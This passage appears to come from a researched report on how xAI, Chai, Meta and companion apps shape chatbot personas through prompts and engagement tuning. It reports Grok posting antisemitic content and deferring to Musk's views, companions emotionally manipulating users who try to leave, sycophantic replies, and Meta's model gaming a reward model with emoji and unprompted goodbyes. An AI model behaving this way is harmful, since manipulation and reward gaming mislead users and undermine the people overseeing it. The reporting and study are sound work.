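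According to xAI, the lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values to make a reply engaging. They also made it reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The second line closely resembles the instruction to match the user's "vibe" in ChatGPT's leaked prompt from that spring. Such an instruction is riskier on X because the post Grok has to mirror may come from a troll, and Grok's reply becomes part of the thread it reads before replying again.

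Parts of this account, including the timing, remain in dispute. MS NOW's opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes an exchange from the weekend before the upstream change, in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood's studios and influence films with progressive ideology. NBC News had found an earlier answer on the same subject in which Grok criticized "antisemitic myths". If the date of the weekend exchange is right, the old instructions cannot explain Grok's reply. The published edit could explain it, unless Hansen is right that the edit came only on Monday. Grok's answers to the same question also vary, so one exchange is weak evidence of any change. But xAI's explanation covers only what Grok posted during the 16 hours, and the published lines may have done some harm before then.

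The blamed lines are also missing from xAI's published prompts. Willison notes in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that the sentence about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in their history. He had first suspected the "politically incorrect" line, as a reader who trusted the repository would. So less than two months after promising to publish its prompts, xAI was running Grok on instructions that nobody outside the company could inspect, though xAI says this was a mistake.

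People also disagree about whether a prompt alone could have caused this. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who finds it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, since a prompt tweak can't push other models into Nazism. That is too strong as a general claim, because persona prompts did get the open models that Lu and colleagues tested to give harmful answers, although the lines xAI blamed are mild compared with those prompts. Willison thinks that even if the prompt set off the behaviour, a model that reacts this way shows a looser approach to safety than other companies take. Musk's explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", also suggests a weakness in the model. An overcompliant model told to mirror its users would produce much the same posts, so xAI's explanation and Musk's may both be right.

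xAI released no figures from its ablations. It could settle most of the dispute by running the threads of 8 July again on the same model, with and without the old lines and the published ones, and reporting how often each version produced hate speech.

### Removal, return and a patch for Grok 4

After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then answering on X. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4, released on 9 July, had the same permission in its own prompt. The instructions that xAI published after the incident kept the permission in a stricter form, requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. They also allowed Grok to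 ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format. On 15 July, about a week after removing the permission from the version on X, xAI restored an earlier prompt that included it.

Meanwhile, users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, abortion or immigration. In one test it ran the search "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The behaviour depended on the wording. "Who do you support" led to a search for Musk's views, while "Who should one support" led to a longer answer with a range of sources. In its own test, carried by SpaceDaily, the news agency AFP found that Grok did not refer to Musk in most cases.

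The published prompt contained no instruction for Grok 4 to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model inferred that Musk's views were relevant to its own from the fact that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave nearly the same explanation, saying that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and looked up what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company.

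xAI edited the prompt twice within a few days. By 13 July it had added a comment saying that this was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it announced a further change, which Willison (2025) traced to the repository. The new text began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As with OpenAI's line about goblins, the prompt edit was a stopgap for a habit that came from the weights.

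The same patch addressed a problem left over from 8 July. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI added a line telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and soon extended it. Restoring an old prompt removes the faulty instruction, but a chatbot that searches the web can still find the posts that resulted from that instruction.

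### The New York Times test

Later in 2025, the New York Times measured how much these edits had changed Grok's political answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, through its API, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes versions from 16 May and from 6, 8, 11 and 15 July. Replaying old prompts separates the effect of the wording from changes in the news or in what users asked. It cannot capture the effect of unpublished instructions, such as the ones xAI blamed for the 8 July incident.

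Two questions illustrate the changes:

| Question | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: cannot say "without neutral statistics" | 6 July: the left, going by "data and analysis" |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two; the alternative is "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), and most of those concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. In its summary, The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on such topics, which understates the finding. With 41 questions, the split might have been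 about 23 to the right, 14 to the left and four unchanged, which is a modest net shift. The larger effect was that Grok's economic and social answers moved apart, and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* also reports a wider gap between subject areas.

The test shows how quickly a prompt edit takes effect. The first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed that shift within days. Grok's answer on gender switched sides in the debate between 8 and 11 July. Retraining could hardly have produced both shifts in that time.

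It also suggests why a prompt is a poor way to set a political position. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on the minimum wage or abortion, so the model has to infer what it implies for each question from what it learned in training. Perhaps the demand for well-substantiated claims moved the answers on discrimination towards published research, while the distrust of the media moved others in the opposite direction. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who told the Times, "It’s not that easy to control," and pointed out that Grok criticizes Musk every day.

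The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the public version's slant came mostly from its prompt. But the leftward shifts in some of the public version's answers suggest that xAI did not intend every result.

### Selection by owner and outcry

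WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes another edit, which shows most directly how Musk's preferences reached Grok. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked this and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of his.

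Every edit xAI made to Grok's prompts meets the first of the three conditions for selection on users, because xAI could have kept the old text. An edit meets the other two only if xAI observed users' reactions and based its decision on them.

| 2025 | Edit | What came before | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Protection for Musk and Trump added | No known complaint | One employee |
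| February | Line removed | Users found it | Outcry |
| 14 May | Reply on South Africa added | No known complaint | One employee |
| 14 May | Line removed | Off-topic replies on X | Outcry |
| 6 or 7 July | Distrust of media and "politically incorrect" line added | Musk's complaints | Owner |
| 7 July | Old instructions restored | Code update | Accident, according to xAI |
| 8 July | Old instructions and "politically incorrect" line removed | Antisemitic posts | Outcry |
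| 13 to 15 July | Reliance on Musk's views ruled out | Users' reports of searches | Outcry |
| 15 July | "Politically incorrect" line restored on X | No reason published | Unknown, but in line with the owner's views |

The removals come closest to meeting all three conditions, since xAI probably would not have made them when it did if nobody had complained. Each was a single round that undid a mistake. The early-July edit is harder to classify. xAI made it after a user objected, so it was responding to a reaction, but users complain about Grok from every political direction. If the user had objected that Grok was too conservative, Musk probably would not have promised to make it more progressive. Users brought answers to his attention, but he decided which ones needed fixing based on his own opinion.

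In some ways this is still a loop, in which xAI changed the prompt, watched what Grok posted, and kept or withdrew the change. But Ash's operator runs randomized tests, whereas Musk mostly reacts to individual replies that somebody has shown him. He can see whether the answer he disliked has changed, but not how the edit affected other answers. About a third of Grok's answers to the Times's 41 questions moved in the direction he presumably did not want.

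Not every prompt change favored Musk's views. The mid-July patch told Grok not to follow his stated beliefs, and xAI described reliance on them as a defect. His views also reach Grok by routes other than the prompt. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* mentions internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, in which xAI advised the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

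### Signs of a user metric

The best counter-evidence is a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. It reports that Musk pressed xAI to make Grok more popular after he left his government post in May 2025. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend conversing with the chatbot. The reporters also obtained prompts for xAI's companion characters that were plainly written to keep users talking. One of the old instructions blamed for the 8 July incident was to "keep it engaging".

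xAI therefore had a metric that could have driven a selection loop, an owner who cared about it and at least some prompts written to hold attention. What is missing is any report that the company compared two prompts on that metric and kept the better one. Writing a prompt with engagement in mind is different from selecting on measured engagement, since the writer may guess wrong and never find out.

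This missing evidence should count for only a little, because companies rarely publish such tests. Details of how OpenAI chose its flattering update came out largely because employees talked to a newspaper. X has more than enough traffic for A/B tests, and it would not be surprising if xAI had run some on Grok's prompts. But the edits on record don't look like results of such tests. The removals and the mid-July patch came within hours or days of public complaints, and the early-July edit followed weeks of promises from Musk. xAI says that people acting without approval made the February and May additions.

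Later reports also describe Musk intervening personally. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with him, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based" (internet slang for boldly indifferent to what others think). In February 2026, a former employee told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make the model less restrained because he sees safety as a kind of censorship, according to Liberal.gr's *Παραιτήσεις στελεχών και επικρίσεις για την ασφάλεια του Grok*. Both sources may have grievances, but their accounts fit the pattern of the 2025 edits.

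### The repository and later incidents

xAI's publication of prompts slowed after the summer of 2025. In late October, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the prompt repository on 2 September. It also listed 46 open issues and 25 proposed changes, so people had taken up the invitation to comment. On 31 May 2026, the tracking site SourcePulse gave the age of the latest change as six months and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive". There had thus been at least one more update, probably in November or December 2025, and then nothing for about half a year.

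Grok itself kept changing during that time. By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection of prompts that users have extracted from chatbots, listed a prompt for Grok 4.2 with several personality variations. The leak doesn't prove that xAI uses this prompt, but its appearance suggests that people no longer expected to find the current one in the official repository. It is unclear whether xAI has resumed publishing its prompts since May 2026.

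The July incident showed that the repository did not always match what ran on X, even when xAI was updating it regularly. Willison noted that staff copied prompts there by hand, and he urged the company to publish them automatically with each deployment. Automatic publication would prevent forgotten updates, but it would still miss instructions that another part of the software adds later.

Outsiders can also check a chatbot's answers for signs of hidden edits to its system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a statistical method that needs only those answers. It tests the method by comparing Grok 4's published prompt with a copy rewritten for the test to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, real prompts as well as short, artificial ones. However, the test covered only one rewrite of Grok's prompt, which was deliberately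 slanted, and a subtle edit would be harder to detect.

xAI has not publicly traced any of the best-known later incidents to its system prompt. When Grok began to rank Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus in late 2025, he blamed some of its answers on "adversarial prompting" by users, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* recalls. In March 2026, X's safety teams investigated racist posts by Grok, and StartupCafe's *Platforma X (Twitter) investighează postări rasiste şi ofensatoare* reports no cause. In August 2026, Grok gave some users nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. xAI may have gained better control of its prompts since 2025, or it may simply explain less.

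Slower changes are hard to interpret without a current public prompt. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six chatbots, in which the simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk and then asked a question. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok's average position across all users hardly changed, so looking only at that average would have missed the shift. The cause could be training, a new system prompt or a reply filter, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which.

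## Persona tuning in companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. The persona is the main thing these apps sell, and they earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they have a stronger reason than most chatbot companies to tune it for engagement. Chai Research and Meta have published results from tuning companion chatbots for engagement on live users. Their experiments changed the model or how the software picked replies, but neither company reports testing changes to the characters' instructions.

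### How a character is put together

One model can play millions of characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a character on Chai as a chatbot prompted to respond as a specific figure in a specific context. At Meta, the model's input consists of a system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far. Apps differ in the details, but an invented character called Marta could be made of these parts:

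| Part of the input | Example | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| App-wide instructions | "Stay in character. Never give medical advice." | The company |
| Persona description | "Marta is blunt and funny and hates small talk." | The character's author |
| Backstory | "She cooked on cargo ships for thirty years." | The character's author |
| Example dialogue | When someone complains about rain, Marta calls it "soup with no ambition". | The character's author |
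| Memory | "The user has an exam on Friday." | Software, drawing on earlier chats |
| Conversation so far | Today's messages | The user and the model |

The example dialogue may affect Marta's voice more than the adjectives do, because examples in the input make a model more likely to adopt a persona.

Who writes a companion's persona depends on the app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps built to simulate relationships. On Replika, users create a single companion after answering a long survey about their wishes and mental health. On Nomi, they describe the companion in their own words. HiWaifu and Linky mainly offer marketplaces of ready-made characters, many written by other users. Paradot lets users create a companion or choose one from a marketplace, and gives each character a job, a city, an age and a list of likes.

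The company controls the model, the memory software and the interface around the chat. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of the apps presenting a character as human. Of these, 84 were in text the model wrote, 67 were in the interface, and 20 could have come from either. Replika, for example, shows the companion in a furnished room and displays a diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Someone who read only the character's prompt, even in full, would miss this part of the persona.

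### Ranking characters by popularity

A marketplace can select personas without anyone editing them. Suppose an app shows characters in proportion to how much people have used them. Let $q$ be the share of viewings that go to characters with some trait, such as clinginess, and suppose that a viewing of one of these leads to $f$ times as many chats as a viewing of any other character. After the app updates its ranking, the share becomes

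$$q' = \frac{fq}{fq + 1 - q}.$$

If clingy characters start with 10% of viewings and get 20% more chats per viewing than other characters ($f = 1.2$), they have 41% of viewings after ten updates and 81% after twenty. This happens without anyone editing a character, even if no one at the company knows that users responded to clinginess.

Such a ranking meets all three conditions for selection on users: the company has alternatives, counts how much people use them, and uses the counts to choose which ones to show. Since a character is largely prompt text, the company is selecting among prompts, and among far more of them than Ash's 19 candidates. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters.

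Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot all display usage and ratings in their marketplaces. The apps also pay users in in-app currency for creating characters, and for creating popular ones. Creators therefore have a reason to imitate the top characters. These imitations would supply the next round of variants, though the researchers did not study whether creators do this.

A ranking measures what users like much less reliably than an A/B test does. Characters near the top get more chats partly because of their position, so a lead gained by early luck can last. People also see a character's picture before they read any dialogue, and on Linky the picture usually shows a highly sexualized woman. A character may be popular because of its picture, and its habits of speech then spread too.

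Popular characters can also influence the model's weights if a company trains on its users' chats. Meta limits each character to 3% of the conversations it selects for training. It also found that when it favored conversations where the model's replies had scored badly, it selected four times too much role-play and romance. Long conversations scored lower regardless of their quality. If Meta hadn't noticed this, it could have accidentally trained its model too heavily on romance.

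### Chai's filter on replies

Chai's 2023 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its chat model, GPT-J, had only 6 billion parameters and would seem very weak today. But the method is still instructive. Irvine and colleagues had the chat model write $N$ candidate replies at each turn, normally four. A reward model, which was smaller still, scored each one, and the user saw only the winner:

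$$r^* = \underset{r \,\in\, \{r_1, \dots, r_N\}}{\arg\max}\ R(r).$$

$R(r)$ is the estimated probability that a reply is engaging. Chai took the labels from users' behaviour in 50 million partial conversations instead of labelling replies by hand. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards, and another if the user did not press the button for a different reply. The chat model's weights did not change.

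Chai tested the filter on groups of at least 10,000 new users each. The paper's abstract reports that average conversation length rose by up to 70% and that this "translates to" more than 30% higher retention. Retention here means the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The detailed results of one 30-day test contradict the idea that longer conversations produced the retention:

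| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations the most helped retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps people are more likely to come back when replies don't annoy them, while a reply that provokes one more message mostly prolongs the current chat. Ash's results also suggested that removing an annoying habit can raise retention.

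Users' explicit ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were the maximum of four stars, which left little to learn from, and the best filter trained on ratings lengthened conversations by only 9.8%. (Irvine and colleagues released the paper with the letter X still standing in for some missing numbers, so a few of its comparisons are impossible to check.)

A filter like this gives the company the final say over how every character on the platform talks, without changing the descriptions that authors wrote. If an author has written a character who says little, the model may draft four short replies, and the user will see whichever one is most likely to get an answer.

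### A different model at every turn

In Chai's next experiment, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Blending Is All You Need*) combined three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters by picking one at random to write each reply. Each model's input included the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so its own replies could take on some of their style.

The paper defines its two measures for a group $G$ of new users who all get the same system:

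$$\text{Retention}(k) = \frac{S(k)}{|G|}, \qquad \text{Engagement}(t) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{u \in G} E_u(t).$$

$S(k)$ is the number of users in the group who chat on day $k$ after joining. $E_u(t)$ is 1 if user $u$ is active within a short window around time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The text describes engagement as time spent per visiting user, but the formula divides by everyone in the group, including people who have left. Engagement defined this way rises whenever retention does, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

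On day 20, the blend did better on both measures than any of its three components. It also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 while using about a twentieth of the computation. But Chai had trained its small models further on conversations and ran them with the reply filter, and the paper mentions neither for GPT-3.5, so engagement tuning may explain as much of that win as blending does. The size of the groups is also unclear, since the text gives at least 10,000 users and a chart caption gives 5,000.

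The character's description stayed the same while the model behind it kept changing, and users came back more often than they did to any of the component models alone. If they noticed the inconsistency, it doesn't seem to have put them off.

### Meta's slower loop

Meta retrains its model in every round. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight released afterwards. In each round, paid annotators compare pairs of replies, and Meta trains reward models on their choices. It then trains the chat model to score highly on those reward models and tests it for a week on roughly 10% of traffic, while another 10% gets the old version.

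Meta reports two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of the test period's days (or similar units) on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, though the paper doesn't say how it measures use. If a new version drove away the lightest users, depth would rise without anyone using the product more, so depth means little without breadth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

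Version 12 failed. Breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, although a reward model trained on users' conversations had rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had learned to score well on the first model, partly, it seems, by using far more emoji. Meta has since treated a gap between the two models' results as a warning and has tried to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%. This limit is a rule of thumb based on one failure among eight releases.

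Meta also decided against training directly on users' clicks. It found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanks them and wishes them good night, so a model trained on the clicks would learn to flatter. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Meta still predicts whether a user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will write again within ten minutes, but it uses these predictions only to help choose example replies for training. Chai's filter used a signal much like the second prediction.

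The company wanted to increase engagement while keeping characters faithful to their instructions. In mildly challenging test chats, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of tests, it fell only from about 27% to 16% by version 15. The improvement came largely from annotators, who marked violations and rewrote the replies. When a model follows such instructions more closely, the author's text has more influence on how the character behaves, which gives a popularity ranking more variation to select from.

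Earlier messages in a chat can still weaken the effect of a model's instructions. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, so that using them could earn no reward. But the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the chat.

### Engagement tests without prompt tests

Chai and Meta have everything they would need for prompt selection, including random assignment, engagement measures and many users. However, the tests they describe varied the reply filter, the model or a feature such as image generation. These papers are evidence of engagement testing, but they do not show that either company selected persona texts or app-wide instructions this way. The experiment on Agnes AI compared two personas, but only once. xAI wrote its companion prompts to hold attention, but the prompts do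 not show that the company tested them. Any of these companies may still test prompts without publishing the results.

### What companions say at goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for manipulation at the moment when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them judged each reply independently. The shares they classed as emotionally manipulative were:

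| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included for contrast. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the companion would suffer and describing it as physically holding the user back.

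The study does not show how these replies arose. A company may have put an instruction in its system prompt, or a character's author may have put one in the character's description. The model may have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction. Selecting for continued conversation could also produce them, because "before you go" usually gets an answer, while a plain goodbye ends the chat. But Chai, which described a filter of this kind in 2023, had the lowest rate of these replies among the five commercial apps, though it may have changed its system since. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the ranking of characters may have played a part there. It can't explain the replies on Replika, where users create their own companion.

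To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, including an ordinary goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The survey used a more neutral version of the ordinary goodbye.

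| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

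The rise in activity "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. It is so large because hardly anyone writes again after an ordinary goodbye. The reply extended chats by about 82 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked equally well after five minutes of chatting and after fifteen.

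Some of the tactics could drive customers away. The replies in which Jessie grabbed the user or pleaded made people much more inclined to quit, warn others and think that the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply did not detectably increase any of these reactions, although people did see it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. A company that chose replies by how long users kept chatting, and watched for complaints, would therefore probably drop the pleading and keep the "one more thing" reply. However, the survey covered a single message from a fictional app, and nobody measured whether real users quit after weeks of such goodbyes.

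Rauh and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they told companions they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the apps replied with sadness or asked why. The companion on Nomi wrote, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." These were single messages, but most of the apps weren't in the other audit.

### When the company changes a companion

Users can become attached to a persona that the company is free to change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) recounts how Replika restricted erotic role-play in February 2023 after an Italian regulator raised concerns. Many users felt that their companion had gone or turned into someone else. The share of negative posts in Replika's Reddit communities rose from 13% to 38%. After ChatGPT switched to GPT-5 in 2025, the share in ChatGPT communities rose from 20% to 33%.

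The figures come from a study of 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*, Replika users mostly expressed sadness, while ChatGPT users were more often angry. In the surveys, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to an ordinary friend. People who post on Reddit after an update were often upset by it, so the percentages don't describe users in general, but they do show that the communities' mood changed sharply.

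Replika made this change for reasons other than a favorable test on users. Landes writes in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that the company later gave some people who had joined before February 2023 limited access to earlier models. If it did so because of complaints, users' reactions determined which persona remained available, at least for those long-standing users.

Attachment also complicates testing. Existing users may dislike any change to a companion they know, even an improvement, so a short test on them favors the existing persona. Chai ran its retention tests on new users, who had no such attachment. A persona that retains new users better can still distress people who have been talking to the old one for a year.

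Regulation also caused the most recent case. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports on people who lost their companions this way, including Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend.

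## What user reactions favour, and over what time span

When a company tunes a chatbot on its users, the prompts that win depend on which reaction the company counts and how long it waits for that reaction. When Meta trained a model to earn heart emojis, the model began to say goodbye too early. A companion app that counts messages would instead favour delaying the goodbye, since that gets people to write more. A chatbot may also change its users over weeks, for instance by making them rely on it, and a two-day test misses this.

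### Five signals compared

| Signal | Delay | Noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or star ratings | Seconds | Few users click, and most star ratings on Chai were the maximum | People who don't click, and errors the user doesn't notice |
| Love reaction (a heart emoji) | Seconds | Very rare | Replies that are useful but not touching |
| Conversation length | Minutes to hours | Every chat has a length, but a few very long ones can distort the average | Whether the user enjoyed going on |
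| Next-day return | One or two days | One yes or no per user | Why the user came back, and slower effects |
| Subscription | Weeks or months | Rare, and affected by price and promotions | People who never pay |

A quick signal lets an operator run many tests, but it can be surprisingly noisy. For a reaction that occurs at rate $p$ in $n$ independent observations, the standard error relative to the rate itself is

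$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, give a Love reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a million messages are enough to estimate the Love reaction rate with a relative standard error of about 3.2%. If 30% of users return the next day, as in the earlier illustration, about 2,300 users are enough to estimate the return rate with the same relative precision.

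Conversation length can be measured for every user, but both enjoyment and frustration can increase it. A user who has to ask the same question three times has a longer conversation than one who gets a good answer at once. On Chai, the reply filter that lengthened chats the most improved retention the least.

Subscribing is the user reaction most closely tied to the company's income, and a cheerful tone alone is less likely to win a subscription because the user has to pay. But a tuning loop on Ash's 48-hour schedule could complete 15 cycles before the first monthly renewal. Users may also keep paying because they depend on the chatbot, whether or not it helps them.

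### What optimizing for hearts did

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They then trained versions of a Llama model using this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Because this training changed the model's weights, the results are evidence about hearts as a training signal rather than about prompts. Meta compared three versions on live users, with at least a million user messages for each version.

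| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The most visible change was a bubblier tone with more exclamation marks. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then replied in much the same way to each later message.

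The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats a million messages as independent although many must have come from the same people. The aggressive version's gain is much clearer, but it is only about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a 10-point increase in the share of first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot will both give it hearts and come back. Even if hearts caused people to return, the aggressive version raised the share of replies that got a heart by only 0.028 percentage points.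 By the same regression, that would raise the odds of returning by roughly 0.02%, so the extra hearts are almost no evidence that more people would stay.

Another advantage of quick signals is that a company can predict them without involving users. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts later measured in live tests. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict. A company that wants to screen hundreds of prompts cheaply may therefore come to rely on signals that mostly measure tone.

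A search for prompts that earn more heart reactions could find the same shortcut, perhaps as an instruction to end every reply with good wishes. Juno's closing question, which won when the measure was whether users returned the next day, might well lose if the measure were hearts.

### Whether people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test whether users rate agreeable replies higher. Scientific American described these experiments, in which the comparison model was critical but polite. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise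 repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality.

The other two experiments used written dilemmas and also varied the reply's style and stated author. Neither a warm, human-like style nor being told that a person had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Merely making a sycophantic chatbot sound more neutral would probably not remove its effect on users' judgement.

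But these comparisons don't show whether adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot makes it more popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an unmodified baseline with an objective persona and two sycophantic ones. Participants gave the objective persona lower ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust, and the odds that they lost confidence were about five times as high as with the baseline. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline, which had the highest average satisfaction and trust. Discussions averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective persona and 3.28 with the more sycophantic one, so a test based on conversation length would hardly have distinguished them.

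These results are compatible if users dislike being contradicted but get little from more flattery than a standard model already gives. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 standard models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Tuning that starts from such a model may not make it much more flattering, but it could be hard for a more candid prompt to win on ratings.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

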